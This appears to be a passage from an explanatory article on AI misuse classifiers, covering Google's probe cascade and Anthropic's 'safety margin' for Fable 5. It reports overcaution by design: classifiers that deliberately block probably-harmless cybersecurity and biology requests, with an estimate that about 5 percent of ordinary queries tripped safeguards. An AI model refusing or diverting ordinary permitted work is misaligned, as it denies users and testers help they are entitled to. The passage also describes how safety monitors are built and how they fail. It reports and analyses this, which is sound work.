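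The cascade from Kramár and colleagues has two thresholds. The probe clears low-scoring prompts and flags high-scoring ones by itself, and Gemini classifies only the uncertain ones in between. Passing about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, however. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this design can block a prompt without running the stronger model, so false alarms among the highest-scoring prompts go unchecked.

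Google has since deployed probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the live system raises false alarms.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the one for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead, which inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would.

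Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. It says Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk professional work, such as penetration testing, because the company can't yet verify who is asking. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, fall between these, and the classifiers block many of them as part of the safety margin. Whether blocking a security researcher's scan counts as a false alarm therefore depends on whether it is judged by the user's intent or by Anthropic's policy.

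The margin was even wider for biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that it could release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, generated new training data from them and retrained it. In tests, the new classifier diverted about 85 percent fewer biology queries to a weaker model. Anthropic says that it still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no detection rate, so the change's effect on security is unclear. Fable 5 continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

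Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), estimated that about 5 percent of a user's ordinary queries triggered Fable 5's launch safeguards. This estimate is rough and covers several subjects, but it is about 100 times the refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Mowshowitz still thought the false alarms worth accepting, because the realistic alternative was to use a weaker model for everything. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

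Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 than for its predecessor, Fable 5, because the newer model was more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) nevertheless reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the card counts a block as a false positive only when the classifier is meant to allow the blocked use.
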